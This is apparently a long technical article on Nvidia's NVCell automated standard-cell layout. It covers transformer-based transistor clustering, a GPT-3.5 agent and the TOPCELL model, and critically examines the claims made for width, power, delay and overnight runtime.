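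The training examples were 250 clean layouts from a 5nm library, with up to 84 transistors each. The network learned from which transistors were next to each other, so nobody had to mark the groups by hand. If y_v and y_u are the final lists for two transistors, their predicted affinity is σ(y_v · y_u), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training raises this value for neighbours in a clean layout and lowers it for randomly chosen pairs. For example, a product of 2 gives an affinity of 0.88. The penalty is then 0.13 if the two transistors are neighbours and 2.13 if they are a random pair.

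The affinities alone did not give very good groups, so Ho and colleagues combined them with the netlist using personalized PageRank. PageRank is the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. It follows an imaginary walker who clicks on links at random and measures how often the walker visits each page. In the personalized version, the walker keeps jumping back to a preferred set of pages. Here the walker moves from transistor to transistor along the connections of the netlist:

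p_new = c × B × p_old + (1 − c) × preferences

The list p holds the walker's chance of being at each transistor, and B gives the chance of each step. Steps between transistors that could share diffusion or a vertical connection get more weight. The preferences are the transformer's affinities for the transistor in question, and c is the chance that the walker follows the netlist instead of jumping.

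Suppose four transistors are connected in a chain, T1 to T4, all steps have equal weight, and c is 0.5. The calculation for T1 is:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| After many rounds | 0.376 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.064 |

The transformer had given T2 a low value, but T2 ends up with three times that value because it is directly connected to T1. T3 stays fairly high because of the transformer's prediction. In Nvidia's experiments the average c was 0.52, so the netlist and the predictions had about equal influence.

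DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, treats each transistor's list as a point in space and groups points that have enough close neighbours. It leaves out isolated points and doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

### How good are the groups?

Ho and colleagues compared the groups with the clean layouts using the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each transistor, a is the average distance to the rest of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if the groups are compact and well separated, and negative if transistors are closer to another group than to their own.

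| | Transformer | Graph network | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without PageRank | 0.42 | 0.21 | |
| With PageRank | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

A score of 0.63 means the nearest other group is roughly 2.7 times as far away as the transistor's own group. For the graph network's score of 0.37, it is about 1.6 times as far. Both the transformer and the PageRank step evidently contribute. But these scores come from the same 250 cells the networks trained on, so they don't measure how well either network groups an unfamiliar cell.

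The layouts are a better test. The new version produced clean layouts for all 94 cells that the first NVCell had failed on, compared with 82 for NVCell 2. The average width fell from 34.97 to 33.60 columns and the average wire length by 3.3%. The network had not seen 35 of the 94 designs before, but it had presumably trained on clean layouts of the other 59, which somewhat favors the new version in the comparison. Ho and colleagues don't give separate results for the two sets.

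Ho and colleagues present stronger evidence in their slides that the method generalizes. They used the network without retraining it on two 3nm libraries, one with 938 cells and five routing tracks and one with 458 cells and four tracks, and report clean layouts for all the cells. Many of these cells probably have almost the same netlists as their 5nm counterparts, but the design rules are different.

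The method was also 12.7 times faster than NVCell 2 on average for cells with more than 80 transistors. There can't be many of these, since only five of the 94 cells have more than 90. The paper's abstract reads as if the speedup applied to all 94, but the gain on smaller cells is unknown. The paper also doesn't give the average running time in hours.

Some of the speedup comes from leaving out NVCell 2's lattice graph model, which made placement 4.33 times slower on average. If that average also holds for large cells, the groups account for a factor of about three. A more exact split isn't possible because Ho and colleagues didn't test the new version without the groups.

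### The shortage of layouts at a new node

The transformer has to learn from clean layouts, but hardly any exist at the start of a port, because the port is meant to produce them. Chia-Tung Ho and Haoxing Ren had only 124 clean layouts when they tried the method at 2nm for *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*. They trained one version of the network on these and another on 512 layouts from 5nm, then tested both on 17 complex sequential cells (cells that store data) at 2nm.

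The version trained on 2nm layouts led to clean results for 13 of the 17 cells, and the 5nm version for 16. On the 13 cells that both finished, each produced the narrower layout four times, and they tied on the other five. The larger set of layouts from the older node was therefore at least as useful as the small set from 2nm. This fits the 3nm result and suggests that the shortage is less serious than it first appears.

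More layouts don't solve the whole problem. Ho and Ren also found it hard to choose which ones the network should learn from. A hard cell's clean layout is often wide, so training on it may teach the network to waste space, but compact examples may teach it groupings that the router can't wire.

Ho and Ren used a language model to find the crowded connections in a failed or oversized layout and regroup a few transistors, as an experienced designer would.

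### GPT-3.5 as a cell designer

They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already a generation old in 2024. Its input was a text description of the netlist, the present groups and the position of each transistor, together with advice from human designers about which connections to examine first. It then worked in a loop called ReAct (short for "reason and act"): the model writes down a thought, calls a tool, and reads the result before its next thought. It could use four tools:

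| Tool | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Get devices from nets | The transistors attached to the connections it names |
| Evaluate clusters | A score for a proposed grouping |
| Save cluster | The updated groups, with no transistor in two groups at once |
| Get best result | The highest-scoring grouping so far |

*LLM Agents for Chip Design* (Ren, 2024) shows one round of this. The model's instructions identify a connection, NET0222, with five source and drain terminals. The model retrieves the transistors attached to it and has them scored as a group. The group scores 0.4875, and the model's next step is to save it and look for more.

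The score estimates how much the transistors in each group could share:

score = sum over groups of (diffusion pairs + common gates) / number of transistors

A diffusion pair is two source or drain terminals in the same row with the same connection. A common gate is a PMOS and an NMOS transistor with the same gate signal. For the six-transistor AND-OR-invert gate from the placement example, counting power and ground as connections, three possible groupings score as follows:

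| Grouping | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six transistors together | (5 + 3) / 6 | 1.33 |
| Each gate's pair on its own | 3 × (0 + 1) / 2 | 1.50 |
| A and B together, C on its own | (3 + 2) / 4 + (0 + 1) / 2 | 1.75 |

In the last grouping, the three diffusion pairs of the larger group are VDD, W and X. This grouping scores highest, which matches the final placement in the earlier example, where A and B were side by side. But the score is too optimistic, because the two PMOS transistors P1 and P2 touch in only one place and can share only VDD or W, while the formula counts both. The formula also ignores wiring. Ho and Ren accepted these inaccuracies because laying out the cell after every step would have taken far too long.

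Each run could have up to 15 rounds of thought, action and observation. Ho and Ren made ten runs for each cell and gave the valid groupings to NVCell, which drew the layouts. They did this twice, starting once from each transformer's groups and layouts.

### What the language model achieved

All 17 cells came out clean from both starting points. These are five of them, with widths in gate columns:

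| Cell | Transistors | Transformer, 2nm layouts | Transformer, 5nm layouts | Best with GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seq1 | 40 | 26 | 31 | 25 |
| Seq3 | 40 | 33 | 26 | 26 |
| Seq13 | 56 | Failed | Failed | 40 |
| Seq14 | 44 | Failed | 36 | 34 |
| Seq16 | 56 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

The largest reduction was on Seq1, from 31 columns to 25, or 19.4%. All the comparisons are with earlier automatic layouts. The paper gives no hand-drawn widths for these cells, so its results don't show whether the model beat a human designer.

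The Seq1 example also overstates the gain, because the other transformer had already laid out that cell in 26 columns and the language model saved only one more. Compared with the better transformer layout for each cell, the language model made seven cells narrower, tied on nine and completed Seq13, which neither transformer could. The average reduction for the 16 cells with an earlier layout was 2.4%, about half of what Ho and Ren report for each starting point separately. Seq16 had the largest reduction, at 12.5%.

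Nvidia's blog post *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* reports the 19.4% alongside "23.5% more" clean layouts than the transformer approach, but the two figures have different baselines. The 23.5 is the difference in percentage points between the transformer trained at 2nm, which produced clean layouts for 76.5% of the cells, and the language model, which did so for 100%. The number of clean cells rose from 13 to 17, or about 31%. The 19.4% is relative to the transformer trained at 5nm, which failed on only one cell. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of agents in chip design, repeats the 19.4% and says the layouts are ranked by characterized area, delay and power, but Ho and Ren report only area, wire length and whether a layout was clean.

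Ho and Ren also tried replacing the language model with simulated annealing, using the same score and some of the same tools. Annealing did worse than no revision, reducing the number of clean cells from 13 to 10 with one starting point and from 16 to 13 with the other. They blame the score, since a search that follows it closely will also follow its errors. The language model had more information, including the old layout and the designers' advice. It also had ten runs per cell, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs for annealing, so some of the language model's advantage may come from the extra attempts.

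The test covered only seventeen cells, and the model is now very old. A current model might do much better, although the next experiment gives reason not to assume so.

### TOPCELL: changing the netlist

Good groups can't fix a circuit whose connections make it hard to wire. *TOPCELL*, published in April 2026, describes a language model that looks for an equivalent circuit with better connections.

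The model's task is very narrow. It reads the netlist and names one internal connection, the pivot. An ordinary program then exchanges the parts of the circuit on either side of it. In the AND-OR-invert gate, W is a possible pivot. The path from VDD to the output first goes through P1 or P2, then through P3. After the exchange it goes through P3 first:

```
Before:   VDD – (P1 or P2) – W – P3 – Y
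After:    VDD – P3 – W – (P1 or P2) – Y
```

The path still conducts under the same conditions, so the logic is unchanged, but different transistors can now share diffusion. The output Y is not a valid pivot because it connects to both PMOS and NMOS transistors. If the model picks such a connection, the program rejects it and prompts the model for another, so even a poor choice can't change the circuit's logic.

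The researchers took all 254 three-input logic functions whose output isn't constant and generated up to 100 equivalent circuits for each. NVCell 2 tried to lay out the resulting 7,918 circuits at 2nm and failed on 2,039. The researchers used those 2,039 to train and test the language model.

Running NVCell 2 after every proposal would have been too slow, so a graph neural network supplied the reward. It had learned from the NVCell 2 results to give wireable circuits a score above 1 and the others a score below −1. The language model then learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of the method that trained NVCell's repair agent. It proposes several pivots for the same circuit, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

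advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

If four proposed pivots earn rewards of 1.5, 0.7, −1.0 and −1.2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.14, so the advantages are 1.32, 0.62, −0.88 and −1.05. Training makes the first two pivots more likely and the others less likely. PPO, the repair agent's method, needs a separate estimate of the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

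The researchers trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger one has 7 billion parameters, and training it took about 17 hours on four A100 GPUs.

| Model | Failed circuits that became routable |
| --- | --- |
| TOPCELL, 7 billion parameters | 77.3% |
| TOPCELL, 3 billion parameters | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, the best model without special training | 59.1% |
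| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 53.0% |

Special training clearly mattered more than size. All 18 models without it scored between 48% and 59%, and the big commercial ones did no better than the small open ones. Their choices may have been close to random, and about half of the circuits may become routable after almost any valid exchange. Testing a program that picks pivots at random would show whether this is so, but *TOPCELL* includes no such baseline.

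Another missing baseline is a program that tries every pivot and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers must have been able to do this for the training circuits, because they used the best-scoring pivot as the correct answer in a separate experiment, where a model trained to imitate those answers peaked at 57%. For circuits this small, trying every pivot may be as practical as asking a language model.

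The case for the language model is stronger when many exchanges combine, since a circuit with n pivots has up to 2^n versions. The researchers put TOPCELL into SO3-Cell, an academic layout program that normally searches all these versions, and generated layouts for ten 7nm gates with four to six inputs. TOPCELL had trained only on three-input functions at 2nm, but by SO3-Cell's own measure, nine of the ten layouts were as good as those from the full search.

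The average speedup was 85.91 times, but the median was about 17. One gate raised the average considerably, taking almost ten hours with the full search and about a minute with TOPCELL, a 562-fold speedup. All ten gates have 12 transistors or fewer, so they are much smaller than the flip-flops that were hardest for NVCell. The speedups are also relative to SO3-Cell, not NVCell.

### Which of these does Nvidia use?

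Nvidia has not confirmed that it uses any of the three in production. Computer Weekly calls NVCell one of the company's most successful internal tools, but it is unclear whether the production version includes the transformer. The transformer is the most likely of the three to be in use, because it finished whole industrial libraries and five of the paper's seven authors list their affiliation as Nvidia rather than Nvidia Research.

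The evidence for the language-model agent is weaker. Nvidia's blog post presents it as a research result, and Ho and Ren tested it on 17 cells. *TOPCELL* comes mostly from the University of Maryland. Ho and Ren co-wrote it and also worked on NVCell 2 and both 2024 papers, but that doesn't mean Nvidia has adopted the method.

Ren has since left Nvidia. The paper lists him under Nvidia but gives an e-mail address at Agentrys, a chip-design startup. Axios (2026) reported in August that Agentrys, with Ren as chief executive, had raised $24.5 million. According to *Agentrys*, a company profile on DAC's website, members of the startup's team helped create NVCell.

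The group's later work at Nvidia has mostly been on other parts of chip design. One exception is *DRC-Coder* (2024), which automates writing the rule checker that NVCell needs for each new process. One language-model agent interprets a design rule, including its drawings, and another writes the code for it. They revise the code until its reports match those of a commercial checker. Nvidia reports in its blog post that this took an average of four minutes per rule for a process below 3nm, instead of weeks, with no missed violations or false alarms on the test layouts.

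Nvidia's list of Ho's publications includes no newer method for laying out standard cells. His 2026 workshop talk, *Learning Agentic AI for Hardware Design Automation*, was about agents that improve with experience, with examples from formal verification and log file analysis. His biography for the talk still includes standard cell layout among his work at Nvidia, so the company may have newer, unpublished versions.

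## Are the generated cells as good as hand-designed ones?

Nearly all the generated cells are at least as narrow as hand-designed ones. At 5nm, the latest published version of NVCell matched the width of the hand-drawn layout for about five cells in six and produced a narrower layout for one in seven. Much less is known about power and delay, for which Nvidia has published only its best results. Dally claimed success on all three measures, and PC Gamer quotes him as saying that NVCell "matches or exceeds the human".

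### Widths in the 5nm library

Nvidia has published results for all three versions on one 5nm library. Its 1,078 cells are all a single row high, and Nvidia compared each finished layout with the hand-drawn one. These are percentages of the whole library:

| Version | Clean | Narrower | Equal | Wider | Sum of the widths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVCell | 91.2% | 11.8% | 77.6% | 1.8% | 91.2% |
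| NVCell 2 | 98.8% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 4.3% | 98.1% |
| 2024 version | 100% | 14.5% | 83.3% | 2.2% | 100% |

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and their slides agree on all these figures. The first row adds up to 91.2% because the original NVCell didn't finish the other cells. In the second row, the width percentages add up to slightly less than the share of clean cells, so about eight finished cells are missing from the comparison. These were probably ties, because outside the 94 hard cells, the original NVCell and NVCell 2 each produced 127 narrower layouts and about 20 wider ones, but NVCell 2 has about eight fewer ties.

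The 2023 paper on NVCell 2, also by Ho and colleagues, gives the share of clean cells as 98.9% and the share narrower than hand-designed ones as 13.9%. The difference in the clean share is one cell. The difference in the narrower share may come from the denominator, since 148 narrower cells are 13.9% of the 1,066 clean ones and 13.7% of all 1,078.

Ren and colleagues reported in 2021 that 15% of the finished cells were narrower than the hand-designed ones, by one to eight columns, and under 2% were wider. In the table above, about 13% of the original NVCell's finished cells were narrower. The results probably come from different libraries, because the lowest wiring layer was M1 in the 2021 paper but is M0 in the 5nm process.

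The share of wider cells more than doubled with NVCell 2 because it finished many hard cells by making them wider. Of its 46 wider layouts, 26 were among the 94 hard cells. The 2024 version reduced the total number of wider layouts to 24.

Judged by width, Dally's claim of "matches or exceeds" holds for 97.8% of the cells in this library, and his stronger claim that the results are "actually better" holds for 14.5%.

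### The hard cells and the 3nm libraries

The same 2024 version produced these results on the hard cells and, without retraining, on the two 3nm libraries:

| Cells | Number | Narrower | Equal | Wider | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cells, 5nm | 94 | 29.8% | 58.5% | 11.7% | 100% |
| 3nm, five routing tracks | 938 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 97.5% |
| 3nm, four routing tracks | 458 | 7.2% | 92.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

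NVCell beat human designers more often on the 94 hard cells than on the rest, but it also did worse than them more often. It made 28 of the hard cells (30%) narrower and 11 (12%) wider. Of the other 984 cells in the 5nm library, it made about 13% narrower and about 1% wider. This makes sense because there are more ways to lay out a complicated cell, so two designers, or a designer and a program, are less likely to arrive at the same width.

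The generated versions of the hard cells were on average 0.9% narrower than the hand-drawn versions, which saved about 28 columns over the whole set. One of the largest cells, a latch with about 100 transistors, took 56 columns instead of 58.

The 3nm results appear only in the slides by Ho and colleagues. Every cell was clean. In the width comparison for the five-track library, the percentages add up to only 97.5%, which leaves out about 23 cells. These cells may have had no hand-drawn counterpart, or one of the percentages may be wrong. If all the missing cells were wider, the share of wider cells would rise from 4.4% to 6.9%.

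The four-track library has the most ties and the fewest narrower cells. Its cells may be simpler, since it has fewer than half as many cells as the five-track library. With so few tracks, there may also be less room to improve on a good hand-drawn layout.

### How much area does this save?

In the 2024 paper, 14.5% of the cells are narrower than those in an industrial standard cell library. The body of the paper states this correctly, but the abstract says the method can "achieve 14.5% smaller cell width", which reads like an average reduction in width.

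Ho and colleagues don't give an average reduction for the whole library, but it must be far smaller. On the hard cells, if each of the 11 wider layouts was one column too wide, the 28 narrower ones saved about 39 columns altogether, or 1.4 each. That is about 4% of a 34-column cell. One column is a larger share of a small cell, so suppose the narrower cells in the full library are 8% narrower on average and the wider ones 8% wider. The average saving is then

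0.145 × 8% − 0.022 × 8% ≈ 1%

This average counts each cell in the library once, but a chip uses some cells far more often than others. According to the slides, Nvidia's GA100 chip contains 1.7 billion standard cells. If the narrower cells are common ones, the chip could save more than 1%, and if they are rare, it could save almost nothing. Ren and colleagues report meaningful reductions in some flip-flops and critical arithmetic cells, which is encouraging because GPUs contain many of both.

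### What were the human designers aiming for?

A comparison of widths is only fair if the human designers were also trying to make the cells as narrow as possible. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't true of every cell in their library, but they don't say how many exceptions there were or why.

A designer might leave a column free to make a pin easier to reach or to keep two sensitive wires apart. In that case, a narrower layout from NVCell would show only that the program was optimizing for something else. The largest reduction in the 2021 paper, eight columns, might be an example, or the cell might have been very hard to lay out by hand.

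A tie with a hand-designed cell means very little for a two-input NAND gate, since almost anyone can find the narrowest layout, but it means more for a flip-flop with 60 transistors. Ho and colleagues show in a chart that, among cells with 32 to more than 76 transistors, the 2024 version matched or beat the hand-designed width more often than NVCell 2 did, so its results don't depend only on easy gates.

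Even so, a tie doesn't prove that a layout is as narrow as possible. The language-model experiment in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* made several of the transformer version's 2nm layouts narrower. The paper, which appeared three months after Nvidia presented the transformer version, says the best existing tools were "still struggling" to produce highly competitive results for complex sequential cells.

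### Power and delay

NVCell doesn't change the transistors, so a generated cell and a hand-drawn one with the same netlist should have similar power and delay. The layout affects both mainly through the wires. If a wire inside the cell accounts for 20% of the capacitance a transistor has to charge, making it a quarter shorter removes 5% of the total and reduces the delay and the energy per switch by roughly as much. Differences of a few percent in either direction are therefore plausible.

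Nvidia has published two sets of figures for the 2024 version:

| | Paper | Slides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Up to 7% better | Up to 8% less delay |
| Power | Up to 8% better | Up to 12% better |
| Area | Up to 4% better | Up to 14.29% better |
| Cells tested | 8 flip-flops | Not stated |

For the paper, Ho and colleagues ran the generated layouts of eight flip-flops through a characterization tool and compared the results with those for the hand-drawn versions. They don't explain how they chose the eight, which make up 0.7% of the library. The slides may cover other cells or later results, since their maximum area reduction is more than three times the paper's. That maximum, 14.29%, is one seventh, which would match a reduction from 28 columns to 24, for example, so it probably describes a single cell.

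Neither source gives an average or mentions whether any cell got worse. An "up to" figure is compatible with no overall improvement. In this invented example, the numbers are the changes in delay for eight flip-flops:

−7%, −3%, −1%, 0%, +1%, +2%, +3%, +5%

The average change in delay is zero and four of the eight cells are slower, although delay improved by up to 7%. The maximum improvement tends to rise with the number of cells tested, even if the program is no better than a human designer on average. The best results for speed, power and area may also belong to three different cells, each of which was worse on another measure.

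It is also unclear what Nvidia measured. A flip-flop has several timing figures, including the delay from clock to output and the time the data must be stable before the clock arrives. Characterization produces a table of values for each, so "up to" may refer to the best cell or to the best entry in that cell's table.

None of NVCell's published cost functions includes power or delay, so the better electrical results were a by-product, perhaps of shorter wires. The slides list layout driven by power, performance and area as future work. Dally may have seen measurements for the whole library by 2026, but the published measurements support his claim for at most a few cells.

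### A narrow cell can be awkward to connect

Width also doesn't measure how easily the rest of the chip can connect to the cell's pins, which Hougardy and colleagues call a critical bottleneck at 2nm. If a pin has only one or two places for a connection, the wire outside the cell may have to take a detour, or a neighbouring wire may block the pin completely.

Cheng and colleagues laid out a flip-flop with 24 transistors under three sets of requirements. For each pin, they counted the vertical wiring tracks that cross it and are free for a connection:

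| Requirement | Output | Clock | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None for the pins | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Each pin on its own horizontal track | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| The same, with at least four access points per pin | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The total rose from 7 to 15 for the same circuit. Giving each pin its own track made the data pin harder to reach until the program also had to provide a minimum number of access points.

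NVCell 2's router chooses pin positions that suit the wiring inside the cell, but they may not be the most convenient for a wire from outside. Nvidia's papers don't compare how many access points the generated and hand-drawn cells have. Nvidia's library rules may require a minimum number, but a count of widths wouldn't show whether the generated cells are above or below it.

Another result from Cheng and colleagues shows that cell width and chip area can be only loosely linked. They assembled an image encoder from cells with different vertical track spacings. Closer tracks made only two of 22 representative cells narrower, by one column each, and reduced the average width by less than 2%, but the finished encoder was about a fifth smaller at the highest target speed. The two narrower cells may be common ones, but most of the reduction in area presumably came from the additional tracks, which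 made the cells easier to connect.

The smaller encoder's drawback was a larger drop in supply voltage on the way to the cells, up to 77.0 millivolts compared with 60.2 in the larger one, even though its power lines were closer together. The same activity in less space draws more current per unit of area. A library of narrower cells could have a similar effect if it shrank the chip without reducing its power use.

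### How well does geometry predict performance?

Two 2026 studies from Peking University offer some evidence on whether designers can judge a layout by its shape. Both trained neural networks to predict a cell's power and delay, so that designers don't have to simulate every candidate. The studies used thousands of automatically generated layouts for ASAP7, the model 7nm process.

In *EPiCell*, An, Guo and colleagues plot the wire length of 120 layouts of one complex gate against a combined score for power and timing. The layout with the shortest wires performed poorly, and the best performer had longer ones. One reason is that total wire length doesn't account for where the wires are. A short stretch of metal on the path to the output can matter more than a long one elsewhere, and two wires side by side add capacitance to each other.

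This matters for NVCell, which prefers the layout with less wire when two clean ones are equally wide. But 120 layouts of a single gate can't show how often that choice is wrong. An and colleagues don't report how well wire length ranks the layouts of other cells, and they don't test width this way.

They do measure how well trained predictors rank layouts, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

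Here n is the number of layouts, and d is the difference between a layout's predicted and true rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0. Suppose a predictor ranks five layouts from fastest to slowest, and their true ranks are 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. This score is fairly good, but the layout the predictor put first is only the third fastest.

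Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FusionCell*, calculated the same score for their own predictor and several others. "Transition" in the table is the time the output takes to rise or fall:

| Predictor | Delay | Transition | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPiCell | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ProtoCellLayout, in the EPiCell tests | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| FusionCell | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Picture of the layout only | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
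| ProtoCellLayout, in the FusionCell tests | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The EPiCell figures are medians over 133 cells with 20 to 30 layouts each, and the FusionCell figures are averages of separate scores for rising and falling signals.

ProtoCellLayout, a neural network from 2025, also takes the layout into account, so its low scores don't show how well a simple rule such as "choose the shortest wires" would work. The closest test of geometry alone is the network given only a picture of the three lowest metal layers. It ranked layouts moderately well by power but much less well by delay. Power depends largely on how much metal the cell charges, which is visible in the picture, while delay depends more on which wires lie on the path to the output.

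FusionCell adds the netlist. One part of the network processes the picture, and another processes a graph of the transistors and connections. The network then combines each transistor and connection with information from the most relevant parts of the picture. EPiCell instead uses a single graph, with separate kinds of nodes for transistors, pieces of metal and power supplies, and passes information along the paths that signals and current take. Both networks score highly, which suggests that the geometry contains most of the necessary information, but that a predictor also needs information about what each piece of metal does.

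ProtoCellLayout's results also show that high overall accuracy can be misleading. In An and colleagues' tests, it explained about 98% of the variation in rise delay across all layouts, but its median rank correlation for layouts of the same cell was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from differences between cell types, such as a large AND gate and a small NAND gate, which are easy to tell apart. Comparing NVCell with a human designer always means comparing two layouts of the same cell, which differ less.

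Neither study included hand-drawn layouts or NVCell's. An and colleagues also chose their layouts to be as varied as possible, so the differences are probably larger than those between two layouts a company would seriously consider. The results mean that the 83.3% of cells that tie on width could still differ in speed and power, not that NVCell's cells are slow. Nvidia has not published the differences in speed and power.

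A predictor of this kind could help NVCell choose between the several finished layouts it already produces per cell when it searches for good weights. FusionCell evaluated all 19,500 of its layouts in 67 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds each, while simulating them had taken more than five days. It needs a finished layout, so it couldn't guide the placement. The main difficulty would be cells unlike those in the training data. When An and colleagues trained EPiCell on only 30% of the cell types and tested it on the others, its average error for rise delay increased from 2.8% to 11.7%, which is probably too high for choosing between two similar layouts.

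### Who can check the comparison?

Nvidia itself made all the comparisons between NVCell and human designers, using private libraries. The 2023 paper replaces the cells' names with labels such as "Flop57" to protect intellectual property. Other researchers can't obtain the layouts or rerun the program. The factory's design rules are also confidential, which is why Zhang and colleagues used ASAP7.

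Nvidia has a strong incentive to judge the cells accurately for its own use, because a slow or badly connected cell could spoil an expensive chip. It has less incentive to publish the cells that turned out worse. Its papers report how many layouts were wider than the hand-designed ones, which makes the width results more credible, but not how many cells had worse power or delay.

A convincing test would characterize every generated cell and its hand-drawn counterpart under the same conditions and report the full range of differences. Building the same circuit from both libraries, as ETH did with its students' cells, would also show whether the pins are easy to reach. Nvidia could run a similar test on ASAP7 without revealing a factory's rules, although success on a simplified 7nm process wouldn't prove that its 3nm cells are equally good.

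## What does "overnight" include, and what is left for engineers?

"Overnight" probably covers only layout, meaning placement, routing and the related rule checks. Engineers still have to prepare the netlists, the cell architecture and the rule checker beforehand, and characterize the cells afterwards. Nvidia hasn't said which of these tasks the old ten months included, and no published paper describes the overnight run.

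### Sixteen seconds per cell

Eighty person-months is about 1,680 working days. For a library of 2,750 cells, the middle of the range Dally gave, each cell therefore used to take one person about 0.6 days, or just under five hours. If the program lays out the cells one after another over a twelve-hour night, it has 16 seconds per cell, about 1,100 times less.

Few cells would be close to either average. Ren and colleagues reported in 2021 that most cells took seconds to a few minutes, and the largest a couple of hours. They don't give a total for the library, but a guess at the mix shows where the time goes:

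| Cells | Number | Time for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest 90% | 2,475 | 1 minute | 41 hours |
| Next 9% | 248 | 10 minutes | 41 hours |
| Largest 1% | 27 | 2 hours | 54 hours |

That adds up to nearly six days. Even if the easiest cells took no time, the run would still last four days. The cells don't depend on each other, so adding servers shortens the run almost in proportion. Three servers would take about two days, and twelve would finish overnight. The two-day figure fits the "couple days" in Nvidia's account of Dally's 2021 keynote.

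One server might even have been enough. The 2021 program used up to 20 threads, or parallel streams of instructions, but Ren and colleagues don't say whether all 20 worked on the same cell. If each cell used one thread, the server could lay out 20 cells at a time and finish in about seven hours. The surprising part of Dally's claim is therefore that the job needs only one GPU, not that it finishes overnight.

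The later versions do more work on each hard cell. The figures Ho and colleagues gave for NVCell 2 imply that one routing attempt takes more than eight minutes, presumably on the hard cells. If 9% of the library is hard, as at 5nm, one attempt at each of those 240 cells would take 33 hours. A search for good weights with 50 attempts per cell would take ten weeks if the attempts ran one after another. The 2024 version was 12.7 times faster on the largest cells. Even if it were that much faster on every hard cell, the search would take five and a half days, or eleven times as long as a night.

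### How could one GPU be enough?

All three published versions ran on servers with Intel Xeon processors and would have made little use of a GPU. A GPU could have run NVCell 2's neural network, which took about 77% of the placement time, but even an infinitely fast GPU would have made placement only 4.33 times faster. It would not have sped up the maze router, which doesn't use a neural network.

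For the same reason, newer GPUs can't explain the change by themselves. In his 2023 slides, Dally gives the V100, which trained the first NVCell, a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and the later H100 a peak of 4,000 trillion. That 32-fold increase comes partly from using less precise numbers, and it applies only to the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need.

Nvidia must therefore have changed the program too, unless Dally was speaking loosely. It may have rewritten the code. Ren and colleagues expected a large gain from replacing Python and Perl with C++, but the 2024 version by Ho and colleagues still used Python and Perl. Code written for a GPU could also work on many cells at once. If it processed 1,000 at a time, each cell could take more than four hours and the library would still be ready by morning.

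Maze searches are hard to run efficiently on a GPU because each takes a different course, and a GPU is fastest when its arithmetic units all do the same thing. In the 2026 conversation, Dally made a similar point about skipping calculations in neural networks. According to Computer Weekly, he warned that irregular work disrupts the predictable patterns that make GPUs efficient.

Nvidia could also have brought back the reinforcement learning placer. It needed only seconds per cell in 2021, and GPUs run neural networks efficiently. This would explain why Dally described the program as based on reinforcement learning. If the placer matches annealing on 97% of cells, according to his 2023 slides, Nvidia could use annealing for the other 80 or so. Routing would still have to finish in the remaining seconds.

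Or "one GPU" may mean one server with a GPU. Such a server also has CPUs, often with dozens of cores, which could do the annealing, routing and checking while the GPU runs the neural networks. Under this explanation, the published program would need the fewest changes.

The overnight run probably does not include the language-model agent, at least not in its published form. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, Ho and Ren used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's servers, so the work was not done entirely on one Nvidia GPU.

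### What has to be ready before the run

The diagrams in Ho and colleagues' papers show two inputs to NVCell, a netlist and a layout specification. The program also depends on other things that somebody has to prepare:

| Needed for the run | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Netlists with transistor sizes | Circuit designers, who simulate the new transistors |
| Cell height, tracks and layers | Engineers, who compare possible architectures |
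| A rule checker for the new process | Programmers, perhaps with help from a language model |
| Settings that depend on the rules | Engineers, for example for the width of the PDA window |
| Trained neural networks | An older node, or new training |

Designers have to set the transistor sizes before running NVCell because it doesn't choose them. If simulation later shows that a cell is too slow and a designer adds a fin, NVCell has to lay out that cell again. Its speed helps most here, since each correction would take a designer hours by hand.

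Preparing the checker may take longer than drawing the layouts. Nvidia's DRC-Coder took an average of four minutes to program each rule. At that speed, 200 rules would take about 13 hours, and engineers would still have to test the result. Hougardy and colleagues reported that their layout program, a rival to NVCell, takes a few weeks to adapt to a new industrial node. Nvidia has published no such figure for NVCell.

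Training can also take longer than a night. For the 2021 routability network, Ren and colleagues had to route about 18,000 placements. At one minute each, that is 300 hours, or 25 twelve-hour nights. Nvidia may not have to repeat this work at every node, since the 2024 network handled two 3nm libraries after training only on 5nm layouts.

Designers were more directly involved in the 2nm experiment with GPT-3.5, where they supplied the first layout of each cell along with its transistor groups. Ho and Ren write that designers can then repeat the regrouping and layout until the cell meets its targets. If the overnight run works like this for difficult cells, someone has to check the results in the morning and decide which cells to run again.

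### What happens to the cells afterwards

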